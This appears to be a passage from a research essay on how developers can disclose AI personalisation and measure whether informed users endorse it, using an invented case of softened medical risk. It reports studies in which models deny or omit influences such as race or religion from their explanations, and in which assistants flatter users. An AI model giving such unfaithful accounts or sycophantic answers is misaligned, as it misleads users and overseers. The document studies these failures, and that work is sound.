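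Inferences are even less visible. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, makes inferences about them, and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. Each person chose about half of the inferences they rated, and the tool added others that it scored as sensitive.

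Participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Sometimes the inference was wrong. One participant had brainstormed about acting for a business class, and the tool listed acting as an interest. In other cases the inference was right but concerned something the person didn't want brought up, such as a legal record connected with gender identity.

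People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (average comfort 1.74) than with intrusive inferences they had expected (3.17). One participant, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." The conclusion bothered her less than not having foreseen that the system could reach it. This is a reason to tell users both what the system inferred and how it did so.

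Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and for what. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to target advertisements, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Each question paired one recipient with one use, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the recipient from the effect of the use. They do suggest that if a disclosure leaves out the purpose, users could approve something they would not approve if they were told the purpose.

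Monteiro and colleagues come closer than Dash and colleagues to testing a disclosure, but their participants judged conclusions about themselves and never saw how those conclusions changed an answer. The anxious patient might be comfortable with "you seem anxious" and still reject what the system did about it. One participant drew this distinction unprompted, suggesting that visible, ad-style recommendations might be less intrusive than an assistant "changing how it talks to you", and adding, "I think that's when it gets creepy." The sample was also young and familiar with AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this study whether ChatGPT makes the same ones.

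### Comparing answers with and without the information

A true disclosure has to state what the answer would have been without the user's information, and the direct way to find out is to run the question again without it. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the model a question alone, with a profile of the user, with retrieved memories, and with both. If an answer changes only when the profile is present, the developer knows to look for the cause in the profile.

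They also devised a measure that fits the softened-risk case closely. Take an item that would be useful to a user, such as the complication rate, and count how often answers leave it out:

> attribute exclusion rate = (share of answers omitting the item for users with a trait) − (share omitting it for users without the trait)

If the rate were missing from 70% of answers to anxious users and 10% of answers to everyone else, the result would be 0.6, and the company could hardly attribute the omission to chance. Wang and colleagues infer from a large value that the trait causes the omission. That seems too strong, because they compared 50 invented users who differed in many ways. If the anxious ones also tended to be older, age might explain the gap. It would be safer to compare profiles that differ only in anxiety.

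Across 13 models, adding personal information worsened answers by an average of 45.9% for irrelevant personal references, 41.7% for narrowed options and 61.7% for sycophancy, on the researchers' own scales. The researchers chose questions that a model could answer without knowing anything about the user, and wrote memories designed to encourage personalisation. The results therefore show that these side effects are easy to produce, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

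A user would want to know whether personalisation changes the style of answers, their substance or both, and comparisons can also show this. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that on one set of questions, six of nine models used significantly more emotionally validating language when they had information about the user. In disputes where the user might be at fault, personalisation made the answers more supportive and less direct but did not systematically change whom the models blamed.

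One weakness of this method is that models usually vary their wording, and sometimes their content, from one run to the next, so a difference between a single personalised answer and a single unpersonalised one may be due to chance. "You would otherwise have been told 3 in 100" is a claim about what the model tends to do, and supporting it takes repeated runs. Wang and colleagues sampled each personalised answer 20 times when they measured omissions.

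The other weakness is that this method can't remove a clue contained in the question itself. Dash and colleagues offer a partial remedy. To protect privacy, they trained models to rewrite messages to reveal less about the sender. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on 36 messages, two of the researchers judged ChatGPT's answers to be as useful after the rewrite in roughly nine cases out of ten. An engineer could rewrite the frightened patient's question in the same way and treat the answer to the neutral version as b(0). This would only approximate b(0), since a rewrite may also lose something that ought to affect the answer.

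### Reading the model's picture of the user

Rerunning the question shows that an answer changed, but it may not show what the model had inferred about the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to read those inferences from inside the model. They trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. These probes are simple classifiers that take the model's internal numbers as input and predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat displayed the current predictions, and users could overrule them and ask for a new answer.

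Changing a user trait could change the facts the model gave as well as its tone. The model offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. When one of the 19 people who tried the dashboard made the same change, the model gave them an eight-day itinerary for the Maldives, though they had asked for ten days. A woman who got better answers when she set her gender to male said it made her sad that the best settings "didn't actually match my profile".

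Participants found the panel useful, and most wanted to keep it. Five were uncomfortable seeing the model's guesses about them, though some of those five would still rather see the guesses than not. Some participants also welcomed stereotyped answers. When the model kept recommending dresses to one man, he wanted clothes for men instead, so he objected to the wrong inference, not to personalising by gender.

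The dashboard has clear limits as a source for a disclosure. After six messages, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over whole conversations, they were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). These figures measure whether a guess fits the person. A wrong guess can still correctly show how the model represents the user, as it apparently did for the man with the dresses. But the dashboard covers only traits the researchers chose in advance, which did not include anxiety.

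Switching the controls from low to high status compares two personalised answers, whereas the endorsement test compares a personalised answer with an unpersonalised one. The switch also works by pushing the model's internal numbers hard in one direction, so it may have a larger effect than the trait would in a normal conversation. The Hawaii example shows how the model can answer when it represents the user as poor, but not that poorer users were routinely getting that answer.

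### Asking the model

It would be far easier to ask the assistant why it answered as it did. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested this on seven models. They generated 120,000 requests for advice on universities or neighbourhoods in the United States. Some requests stated the user's race, and others only hinted at it, such as by mentioning an organisation or using a dialect. The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations.

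When the cue was only a hint, the models acknowledged an influence at most 7.7% of the time, yet their recommendations still shifted. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied that race had played a part, the neighbourhoods it had suggested to Black users had on average 17.1% Black residents, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no cue about identity. The denials were somewhat informative, since the average was 36.5% when the model acknowledged the influence, but a user who trusted them would often have been misled.

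*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a practical definition of a faithful explanation, based on adding one piece of information to a request and checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the addition. In the symbols used here, an explanation is faithful if it mentions *i* when b(i) differs from b(0), and doesn't mention it when they are the same. A model can therefore fail by not mentioning the patient's anxiety when that is why it left out the figure. It can also fail by saying "I kept this gentle because you seemed worried" when it gives every user the word "uncommon".

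In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. They compared pairs of applications that differed in one respect, looking for differences that swayed decisions but seldom appeared in the model's written reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 4, a sentence about an applicant's religion raised the approval rate for members of minority religions by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one version of the applicant and as acceptable for the other.

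Each of those explanations would look sensible to someone who saw only one of them, so this kind of failure is hard for a user to catch. However, the models cited many of the other factors the researchers tested. The decisions also concerned applicants rather than the person talking to the model, so the results apply to personalisation only by analogy.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasons they stated for opposite answers were 96% as similar as those they stated for matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age, then told them the correct age and asked them to explain themselves. DeepSeek V4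 gave the most self-critical explanations, but it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six when judging texts blind. A model's fluent admission of stereotyping is evidently no sign that it can tell when it is stereotyping.

More encouragingly, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models explain their own predictions better. When asked to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change, larger models succeeded much more often. But picking out the words that matter when asked is easier than volunteering an influence the user has no reason to suspect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves, which would cast doubt on the favourable results as much as the unfavourable ones.

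*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains how such failures can happen. A model produces its explanation in a separate computation after the answer, and that computation may not use whatever drove the answer. If an explanation omits a cause, a reader cannot tell from the omission alone whether the second computation failed to use the cause or used it without naming it. The difference matters to someone trying to repair the model, but the patient is equally uninformed in both cases.

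For now, a developer should run comparisons to establish what changed, and treat the model's own account as a suggestion about what to compare. Neither method can establish the purpose of the change. The model may have no information about why the company kept a behaviour that increased use, so someone at the company has to state the reason in the disclosure, and someone outside the company ought to be able to check it.

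### Completeness and comprehension

The patient's notice is about 150 words long, longer than many of the answers it might accompany. If personalisation changed forty answers in a month and each came with a notice of that length, the user would have about 6,000 words of notices to read. Most people wouldn't read that much, and a user who gives up halfway can remain uninformed even if the disclosure contains everything she needs.

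Researchers have already had to compromise on how much to tell users. Chen and colleagues displayed only the model's top guess for each trait, to avoid overwhelming people. Monteiro and colleagues found that users' objections depended heavily on context, which favours asking about each inference as it arises, but they recognised that this would take effort and left open how to balance the two. Even with short questions, about half of their participants found the idea of outside tools acting on their behalf too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

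The obvious compromise is a one-line notice with the details a click away. Many users will judge by that line alone, so a sensible rule is to start with the fact most likely to change their minds. The patient's notice would say, "This answer left out the complication rate because the system judged you to be anxious." In the cancellation case, the notice would give the prediction that prompted the warm tone. The short-answers case needs no notice, because the user already knows.

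To follow this rule, a developer must know something about what changes people's minds, and can learn that only by trying different versions of the notice on actual users. The rule also favours the majority. Suppose most patients care about the missing figure, so a shortened notice mentions it but leaves out the three messages the system used to infer their mood. A patient who doesn't want the figure but hates being analysed would approve the adaptation after reading the short notice, though he would have rejected it after reading the long one.

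## How can informed endorsement be measured by asking users?

To learn whether users would endorse an adaptation, a developer can tell some of them about it and see what they do. Comparing their behaviour with that of similar users who don't know about the adaptation also shows how much its popularity depends on ignorance.

### The reveal-and-ask procedure

The procedure has six steps.

1. Specify the behaviour and its unpersonalised alternative. In the softened-risk case, b(i) calls serious complications "uncommon" and b(0) gives the figure of 3 in 100. The developer should fix both before collecting any data, since a poor b(0) would flatter b(i).
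2. Write a neutral disclosure. A good test of neutrality is whether a colleague who hopes users will keep the behaviour and another who hopes they will reject it both accept the wording as fair.
3. Check comprehension with a question or two, such as "What did the assistant leave out of this answer?"
4. Assign users at random to judge the behaviour with or without the disclosure. If users decided for themselves whether to read it, the suspicious ones would read it more often, and the comparison would partly measure temperament.
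5. Let users keep, change or switch off the behaviour, and then do what they chose.
6. Ask again after some weeks, when any shock has faded and users have seen more of the consequences.

Users who don't get the disclosure see the same softened answer and the same options, perhaps labelled "keep answers like this", "try a different kind" and "switch off personalisation".

In a medical case, this leaves some people without a figure they may need, so a developer shouldn't do it to patients who are still deciding whether to have an operation. It could instead ask volunteers to imagine facing that decision, or give everybody the figure before the session ends. With the second option, both groups know about the softening by step 6.

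### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 400 people have received the softened account. Of the 200 who don't get the disclosure, 142 (71%) keep it. Of the 200 who do, 76 (38%) keep it. The difference is 33 percentage points, and the usual formula gives the margin of error for a 95% interval:

> 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 0.09

The interval therefore runs from about 24 to 42 points. Chance differences in who ended up in each group are very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

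The endorsement test, though, depends on the 38% of users who would keep the softened account after the disclosure. The 33-point difference measures how much support the behaviour loses when people find out about it. If support for another behaviour fell from 95% to 80%, most informed users would still want it. If 20% kept a behaviour with or without the disclosure, most users would reject it even though the disclosure made no difference. The 38% has its own margin of error of about 7 points, so the true share probably lies between 31% and 45%.

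Even that may be too high, because some users won't have understood what they read. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviewed experiments that told people about nudges. In several, about half of the participants or fewer correctly answered simple multiple-choice questions about the nudge. Suppose that half of the informed group in the example misread the notice and acted as if they had never seen it. About 71 of those 100 people would keep the softened account, so only 5 of the 76 keepers would have understood what they were keeping. Informed endorsement would then be 5%.

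Dropping everyone who fails the comprehension question undoes the random assignment, because one group would then contain only careful readers while the other would still contain everybody. Michaelsen suggests screening both groups with the same general attention check and testing separately, beforehand, whether people understand the disclosure. A developer could then rewrite the disclosure until nearly everyone passes that earlier test.

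The result also depends on which options users are offered. Suppose that, of the 124 informed users who didn't keep the softened account, 90 chose to get the figure with an explanation and 34 switched the adaptation off and got the bare figure. The endorsement test compares only b(i) with b(0), so the developer asks the 90 what they would choose if the explained figure weren't available. If 30 of them preferred the softened account to the bare figure, adding them to the 76 who kept it would put strict endorsement at 106 out of 200, or 53%. The softened account would pass for a narrow majority of users, even though more of them wanted the explained figure (45%) than wanted to keep the softened account (38%). A developer with these results should probably offer the explained figure instead of choosing between the other two.

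### Choosing between a default, an opt-in and a ban

Suppose now that the developer can offer only the softened account and the bare figure, and that 38% of informed users want the softened one. Whether it should be the default depends on how much is at stake for each kind of user. Let p be the share who would endorse the behaviour, G what each of them gains from it, and L what each of the others loses by receiving it. If users stay with whatever default they get, then:

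> the default does more good than harm if p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (L + G)

If gains and losses are equal, the threshold is 50% and the softened account fails. If going without the figure harms those who want it four times as much as the softening helps the others, the threshold rises to 80%. But if the softening lets frightened people sleep and only mildly annoys the rest, the gain might be twice the loss. The threshold would then be 33%, and the softened account would pass with 38%, though not safely given the margin of error.

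The experiment gives a value for p, but someone has to judge G and L. A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the result will be tempted to choose one that suits it, so it should publish the threshold beforehand.

An opt-in lets the 38% have the softened account without imposing it on anyone else. This is attractive because people often disagree about the same adaptation. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), participants judged how AI advice changed when the model was told that the user was autistic. They disagreed about whether some of the changes were harmful bias or helpful personalisation.

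If patients have to opt in to a softened account, the setting comes too late for someone who has already read "3 in 100". If the softened account is the default, the patient doesn't know that there is anything to change. The assistant could avoid both problems by asking, before its first answer about a medical risk, whether the user wants figures.

The result doesn't support a ban, because a ban would take the softened account away from users who knowingly chose it. Even if only 2% had chosen it, the other 98% would lose nothing if it were given to that 2% alone. An argument for a ban would need other evidence, for example that patients who asked for softened accounts were agreeing to operations they didn't understand.

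### Approval, choice, payment and regret

Users can endorse a behaviour by pressing "keep". Researchers can also ask users whether they approve of it, find out what they would pay for it, or check later whether they regret it. These measures can give different results.

Stated approval is the easiest kind of endorsement to collect, and it can cover policies and situations that users haven't met yet. But users give up nothing by stating it. In surveys, people generally say they prefer open influence to hidden influence, yet Michaelsen found that people in experiments seldom objected more to a nudge after learning about it. The surveys also tend to compare options that differ in more than openness, such as enrolling employees in a medical plan automatically and telling them about its benefits. Someone who prefers the second may care about openness or may just dislike automatic enrolment.

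Online comments are even easier to collect, and people who discuss sycophancy at least know about it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5% of the online discussions covered expressed serious concern and about 10% were positive. But people who post about a chatbot's sycophancy aren't a random sample of its users.

A choice with consequences is better evidence, although people can make one without knowing much. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system. Asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants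 to say that the system they picked gave the most useful advice. Trying all three gave participants something close to the comparison between b(i) and b(0), but they were not told that one system was there to flatter them. A reveal-and-ask test could start from this design and add that disclosure.

Neither approval nor choice shows how strongly people feel, which is what G and L are supposed to represent. Economists try to measure this through willingness to pay. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied home energy reports, letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours'. About 10,000 gas customers in upstate New York received them for one winter. The researchers then asked them to choose between a second winter of reports and cheques for different amounts. The choices determined what each household received, so people had a reason to answer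 honestly. They could also show that they would pay to stop the letters.

Households valued another winter of the free reports at just under $3 on average, but that average hides the 34% that valued them at zero or less. The researchers also estimated that households valued the reports at about 54% of what they saved on energy. The rest was offset by burdens such as expense, time, discomfort and possibly guilt. In the published version of the study, Allcott and Kessler (2019) estimate that evaluations which ignore these burdens might overstate the benefits of the reports by $620 million. A developer makes a similar mistake if it measures only whether an adaptation changes what users do.

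Allcott and Kessler's results are also discouraging for opt-ins. People were so reluctant to act that, even on generous assumptions, letting households sign up was unlikely to produce much larger gains than sending the reports to everyone who didn't refuse them. An opt-in for softened accounts might similarly reach few of the 38%, which is another reason to ask users directly.

A developer could use the same method to ask how large a discount users would want for accepting softened medical answers for a year. Households knew what was in the letters after a winter of reading them, but users wouldn't learn what the system had left out from a year of softened answers. They would need the disclosure before naming a price. Money is also an awkward measure of this kind of objection. A rich patient can offer more than a poor one who cares just as much, and some patients will offer nothing because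 they think a company shouldn't charge for a figure it gives everyone else.

Whether users later have regrets reflects consequences they couldn't foresee. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) showed in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* that researchers can follow up a large group. They assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships, and a control group about hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later.

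By then, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. In half of the advice conversations, the model had personal details about the participant, which raised the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who received personalised advice also reported higher wellbeing than those who received unpersonalised advice. But getting advice temporarily lowered wellbeing compared with talking about hobbies, and made no lasting difference.

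The extra four points could show that people endorse personalised advice, or just as well that it is more persuasive. The wellbeing result is better evidence of endorsement, but it doesn't show whether participants would have approved of how the model used their details. To find that out, a follow-up would have to describe the adaptation to participants and ask whether they were glad of it.

Regret is also a poor guide when harm is rare. In the softened-risk case, 3 in 100 patients have a serious complication, or about six in a group of 200. Few of the others would have any reason to regret the softened account, even if most patients would have wanted the risk figure before agreeing to the operation.

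### What happens when researchers tell people

Much of the experimental evidence on disclosure concerns defaults. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked several hundred alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of *The New York Times* to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person would want if too ill to say. The researchers ticked an answer in advance for each of five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. They randomly gave some people a form that favoured prolonging life and others one that favoured comfort.

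Among people who didn't know about the defaults, 46.9% of those with the comfort form chose comfort, compared with 30.2% of those with the other form, a gap of 17 points. When the researchers explained the defaults beforehand, the gap shrank to about 10 points. The people who hadn't known then learned about the defaults and chose again on a form with nothing ticked. The gap between the two groups was still 11 points.

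Loewenstein and colleagues see this as good news for policymakers, who could be open about a default without losing most of its effect. But it also makes informed endorsement harder to measure. The two groups had the same information and a blank form, and differed only in which form they had happened to see first, so their answers can't both show what people would have wanted without that influence. When asked about the overall goal of care, however, about 80% chose comfort whichever form they had, so the default mattered only for the detailed questions.

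In a reveal-and-ask test, people who have been getting softened answers may choose to keep them partly because they already have them. To help detect this, a third group could receive the standard answer first, then read a disclosure describing the softened alternative, and choose between the two. If 38% of people who started with the softened answer wanted it, but 20% of those who started with the standard answer did, the developer should report both numbers.

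Other experiments mostly agree that disclosure doesn't stop defaults from working. Michaelsen singles out one by Bruns and colleagues (2018) because its stakes were comparatively high. A default encouraged participants to donate €8 of their €10 fee, and telling them about its influence or purpose didn't significantly change what they gave or make them see the default as more manipulative. Michaelsen found one exception among experiments on defaults with real stakes, in which disclosure reduced the share of people donating part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. A meta-analysis of 19 studies, co-written by Paunov, found no difference in effectiveness between open and hidden nudges.

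Only two of those 19 studies took place in the field, and many people in such experiments don't understand the disclosure or have little to lose by accepting the default. They are also responding to a form that treats everyone in their group alike. A person who learns that an assistant guessed his state of mind and changed the medical information it gave him has more to object to.

Nobody appears to have published a full reveal-and-ask test of a personalised AI assistant, but two experiments from 2026 come close. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some people saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the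 second added that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also said that this had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

Telling people only that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the model a little less and think it less objective. They also made people less inclined to use it again, by 0.15 standard deviations for the shorter warning and 0.11 for the longer one. These small effects are the closest the experiment came to showing a change in endorsement.

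However, neither warning reliably made participants less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship, though the experiment can't rule out a small reduction in their certainty. The warnings also didn't make people feel less understood or cared for. If the customer in the cancellation case learned what triggered the assistant's warmth, they might therefore discount it less than one would expect.

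The banner was still far from a full disclosure. According to the banner, the chatbot "may" agree with people, but the researchers had instructed it to take their side. Participants learned of this instruction only after answering the questions, and they had no balanced reply to compare with the flattering one. Telling them "this model would have taken your side whatever you had done" and showing them a balanced reply might have changed more minds.

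The other experiment did ask people to judge again after learning more. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), participants received daily messages for four weeks encouraging healthy behaviour. The messages came from five methods, some of which used a language model to personalise the text, while others sent fixed templates. At the end, nine participants ranked ten of their own messages, heard how each method worked, and ranked them again.

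Messages that the language model generated without the participant's history worsened from an average rank of 3.5 to 4.1. Template messages chosen by an algorithm that learned from the participant's ratings improved from 7.2 to 6.6. The researchers suggest that people expected more of methods that sounded sophisticated and ranked those methods' messages lower for falling short. One participant said they would trust "the learning system" more than "just normal AI".

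Nobody returned to their original ranking, which the researchers take to mean that the new preferences were stable. That conclusion seems too strong for nine people in a single interview, especially without a comparison group who ranked the messages twice and learned nothing in between. Participants also kept ranking the personalised messages well above the templates. A more useful finding is that they reacted partly to how impressive a method sounded, and a disclosure can easily influence that impression by accident.

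### What can distort the answers

Wording can bias people for or against what it describes. A patient will probably judge the assistant more harshly if he reads that it "withheld" a figure than if he reads that it "spared" him the figure. Michaelsen describes experiments in which a disclosure told participants that by going along with the nudge "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". This is close to an instruction, and many participants in such experiments depend on the researchers' approval to get paid. In another experiment Michaelsen cites, a disclosure message changed behaviour even without the default it was supposed to explain, and its effect was nominally larger than the default's.

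A developer can test several fair wordings and report the full range of results. If the share of users who keep the softened account varies only from 35% to 41%, the wording hardly matters. If it varies from 20% to 60%, a single figure would be misleading, though this leaves open whether users have a true preference to discover. An outside group should write at least one of the wordings, because the developer has an interest in the result.

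Some users may also be alarmed by any disclosure. Wording such as "the system inferred" can make a harmless adaptation sound sinister, and people may react badly just because they were told late. Michaelsen reports that in some experiments people thought worse of those who had nudged them when they found out afterwards, but telling them in advance generally had no such effect.

A developer can estimate this reaction by disclosing a harmless adaptation in the same style. Suppose another group of users learns that the system inferred from their spelling that they use metric units. If this disclosure lowers the share who keep the adaptation by 8 points, perhaps about 8 points of the 33-point fall in the softened-risk case also come from surprise. Subtracting 8 from 33 gives only a rough estimate, because news about a missing medical risk is likely to cause more alarm than news about metric units.

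Asking users again after some weeks gives initial alarm time to fade, but habituation may then affect their answers. Suppose 38% of informed users keep the softened account at first and 50% want it six weeks later. The new supporters may have decided on reflection that the softening suits them, or they may have got used to it and stopped caring. Repeating the comprehension question helps distinguish these explanations. If most of the new supporters can still say what the assistant leaves out, their change of mind deserves some weight. If they have forgotten, their later answers are no better informed than those of users who never saw the notice.

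The follow-up can also mislead if unhappy users have left. Of the 93 people who enrolled for the health messages, 54 completed at least one daily assessment, 28 filled in the final questionnaire and nine gave an interview. In a commercial product, those who disliked an adaptation most may have cancelled their accounts. The developer should therefore count everyone it originally assigned and report how the result would change if all the missing users had rejected the behaviour.

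Endorsement is hardest to measure for behaviours that stop working once the user knows about them. Many influences still work after disclosure, as the experiments on defaults and flattery show, but the softened account of a patient's risk can't comfort him in the same way once he has read the number in the notice. When he presses "switch off", he may be rejecting the policy, or he may see no point in vague wording about a risk he now knows.

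It would help to ask the patient separately whether the assistant was right to soften the answer he received and whether he wants softened answers in future. His replies can reasonably differ. Someone may be delighted that friends lied to him to keep his birthday party a surprise, yet be unable to request another surprise for next Saturday because he would be expecting it. If the patient approves of the past answer but doesn't want more like it, a "keep" button will record only the second reply.

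Asking users about the policy before there is any particular figure to hide avoids much of this problem. The developer could show a new user an example about somebody else's operation and ask which kind of answer he would want. If he asked about an operation of his own months later, he would get that kind of answer. After the operation, the developer could show him what the answer had left out and ask whether he was glad of his choice.

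## How can endorsement be predicted for users who are not asked?

Even if an experiment shows that 38% of informed patients want the softened account, the developer doesn't know whether the next frightened patient is one of them. The assistant could ask, but it can't ask about every small change to its answers, so for most adaptations the developer can only predict what the user would say.

The developer has to predict the user's verdict after disclosure, not his rating of the answer. (Whether he has a settled verdict to predict is a separate difficulty.)

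### Correcting for what people don't know

Political scientists have a similar problem when they ask how people would vote if they knew more. In *Uninformed votes*, Bartels (1996) used surveys taken after six American presidential elections to compare well-informed and less informed voters with similar social and demographic characteristics. He used the differences to estimate how each voter would have voted if fully informed.

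A developer could do the same for an adaptation. Let K be how much a user knows about the adaptation, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything in D, and let x be a trait of the user. Bartels used a probit model, which here could take this form:

> probability of approval = Φ( K × (a₁ + b₁x) + (1 − K) × (a₀ + b₀x) )

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. K mixes the two inner brackets, the first of which describes people who know everything and the second people who know nothing. The developer fits the four weights to survey answers and then sets K to 1 for everyone, which leaves Φ(a₁ + b₁x).

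Suppose a survey finds that 71% of patients approve of the softened account, though few of them know that it leaves out a figure. The trait x is 1 for the 40% who have had an operation before and 0 for the other 60%. If the fitted weights are a₁ = −0.25 and b₁ = −1.03, the predicted approval rate among fully informed patients is Φ(−0.25), or 40%, for those who have not had an operation and Φ(−1.28), or 10%, for those who have. The average is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%, far below the 71% in the survey.

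Bartels found that voters' actual choices differed from his estimates of their informed choices by about ten percentage points on average. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. Althaus (1998) made a similar correction to policy opinions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* and found that ignorance could make the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others.

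Errors seem less likely to cancel out when an adaptation is hidden, because users of the softened account all lack the same fact, one that would put many of them off.

The main objection to this method is that knowledgeable people may differ from everyone else in ways the survey didn't measure. Patients who know about the softening may have found out because they already distrusted the assistant and pressed it for numbers. The model would then attribute their disapproval to what they know, when some of it comes from distrust, and the 28% estimate would be too low. If the developer had told randomly chosen patients about the softening, it might have found 38%, as in the earlier invented experiment. The developer could add a question about trust to the survey, but it could never be sure that the survey covered every relevant difference.

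The survey may also include very few well-informed people. If hardly anyone scores above 0.3 on knowledge, the estimate for fully informed people (K = 1) is an extrapolation from people who know a little.

The equation is probably most useful when fitted to the results of a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who is informed. The developer can still use the trait x to make different predictions for different kinds of patient. But patients with the same recorded traits all get the same prediction, however unusual they are in other ways.

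### Asking someone who knows the person

When an adult patient can't make a decision, doctors usually ask someone who knows them. This relative or other surrogate often has to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that doctors should act on the answer. Prediction can help only with the factual question.

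Researchers use hypothetical cases to test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, because an unconscious patient can't confirm a surrogate's answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a case in which a patient says whether she would want treatment if a stroke had left her in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. Her surrogate then predicts her answer without having heard it.

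*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of this kind, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. The dementia studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* had a similar median accuracy of 71%, but results ranged from 33% to 100%. In one of these studies, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. Discussing preferences beforehand may therefore help, but not reliably.

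These surrogates were mostly close relatives or people the patient had chosen. A company should therefore be cautious about assuming that a year of stored conversations lets its assistant predict what a user would endorse.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would use surveys of many people's backgrounds, values and treatment preferences to estimate what an incapacitated patient would most likely want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a sample of her demographic group and ignores her own reasons. The same objection could apply to the correction for voters' knowledge.

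Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded by proposing to further train a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Survey data might suggest that most young women like her would refuse it, while a model trained on her own writing might indicate that she would accept it.

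Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a model trained on a patient's writing to predict her wishes is no use, whether or not the writing contains evidence of them. If it does, people should read that evidence directly, because training the model removes information about whether she was joking, whom she was talking to and how long ago it was. If it doesn't, the model will still produce a plausible answer in her style, but will base it on patterns from the general population. Marchegiani would rather have an AI system find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, to her family and doctors.

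This criticism applies well to the softened-risk case. If the patient wrote in March that he always wants to see the numbers, the assistant should use that statement, and nobody needs a model to simulate him. But Marchegiani's division is too sharp when the evidence is many weak clues. Suppose the patient has never mentioned medical risk, but he asks for failure rates when he buys a car and reads the small print on his insurance. Neither clue is decisive, but together they make it more likely that he wants the figure. A predictor could weigh them, provided it also reported how unsure it was. Earp and colleagues suggest this safeguard and accept that overconfident predictions are a danger.

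People may also care about how someone predicts their wishes, an objection that Earp and colleagues attribute to Mainz. A patient might be content for doctors to consult her medical questionnaire but hate them reading her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would therefore let people decline the predictor or limit the data it uses. Information can change these preferences too. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritised involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

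Doctors tolerate inaccurate predictions of a patient's wishes because they may otherwise have no information at all. An AI company can usually ask its users, and predicts their answers mainly to save them and itself the trouble of a question. An accuracy of 70% might therefore be welcome for an unconscious patient with no relatives but too low for an assistant that could have asked.

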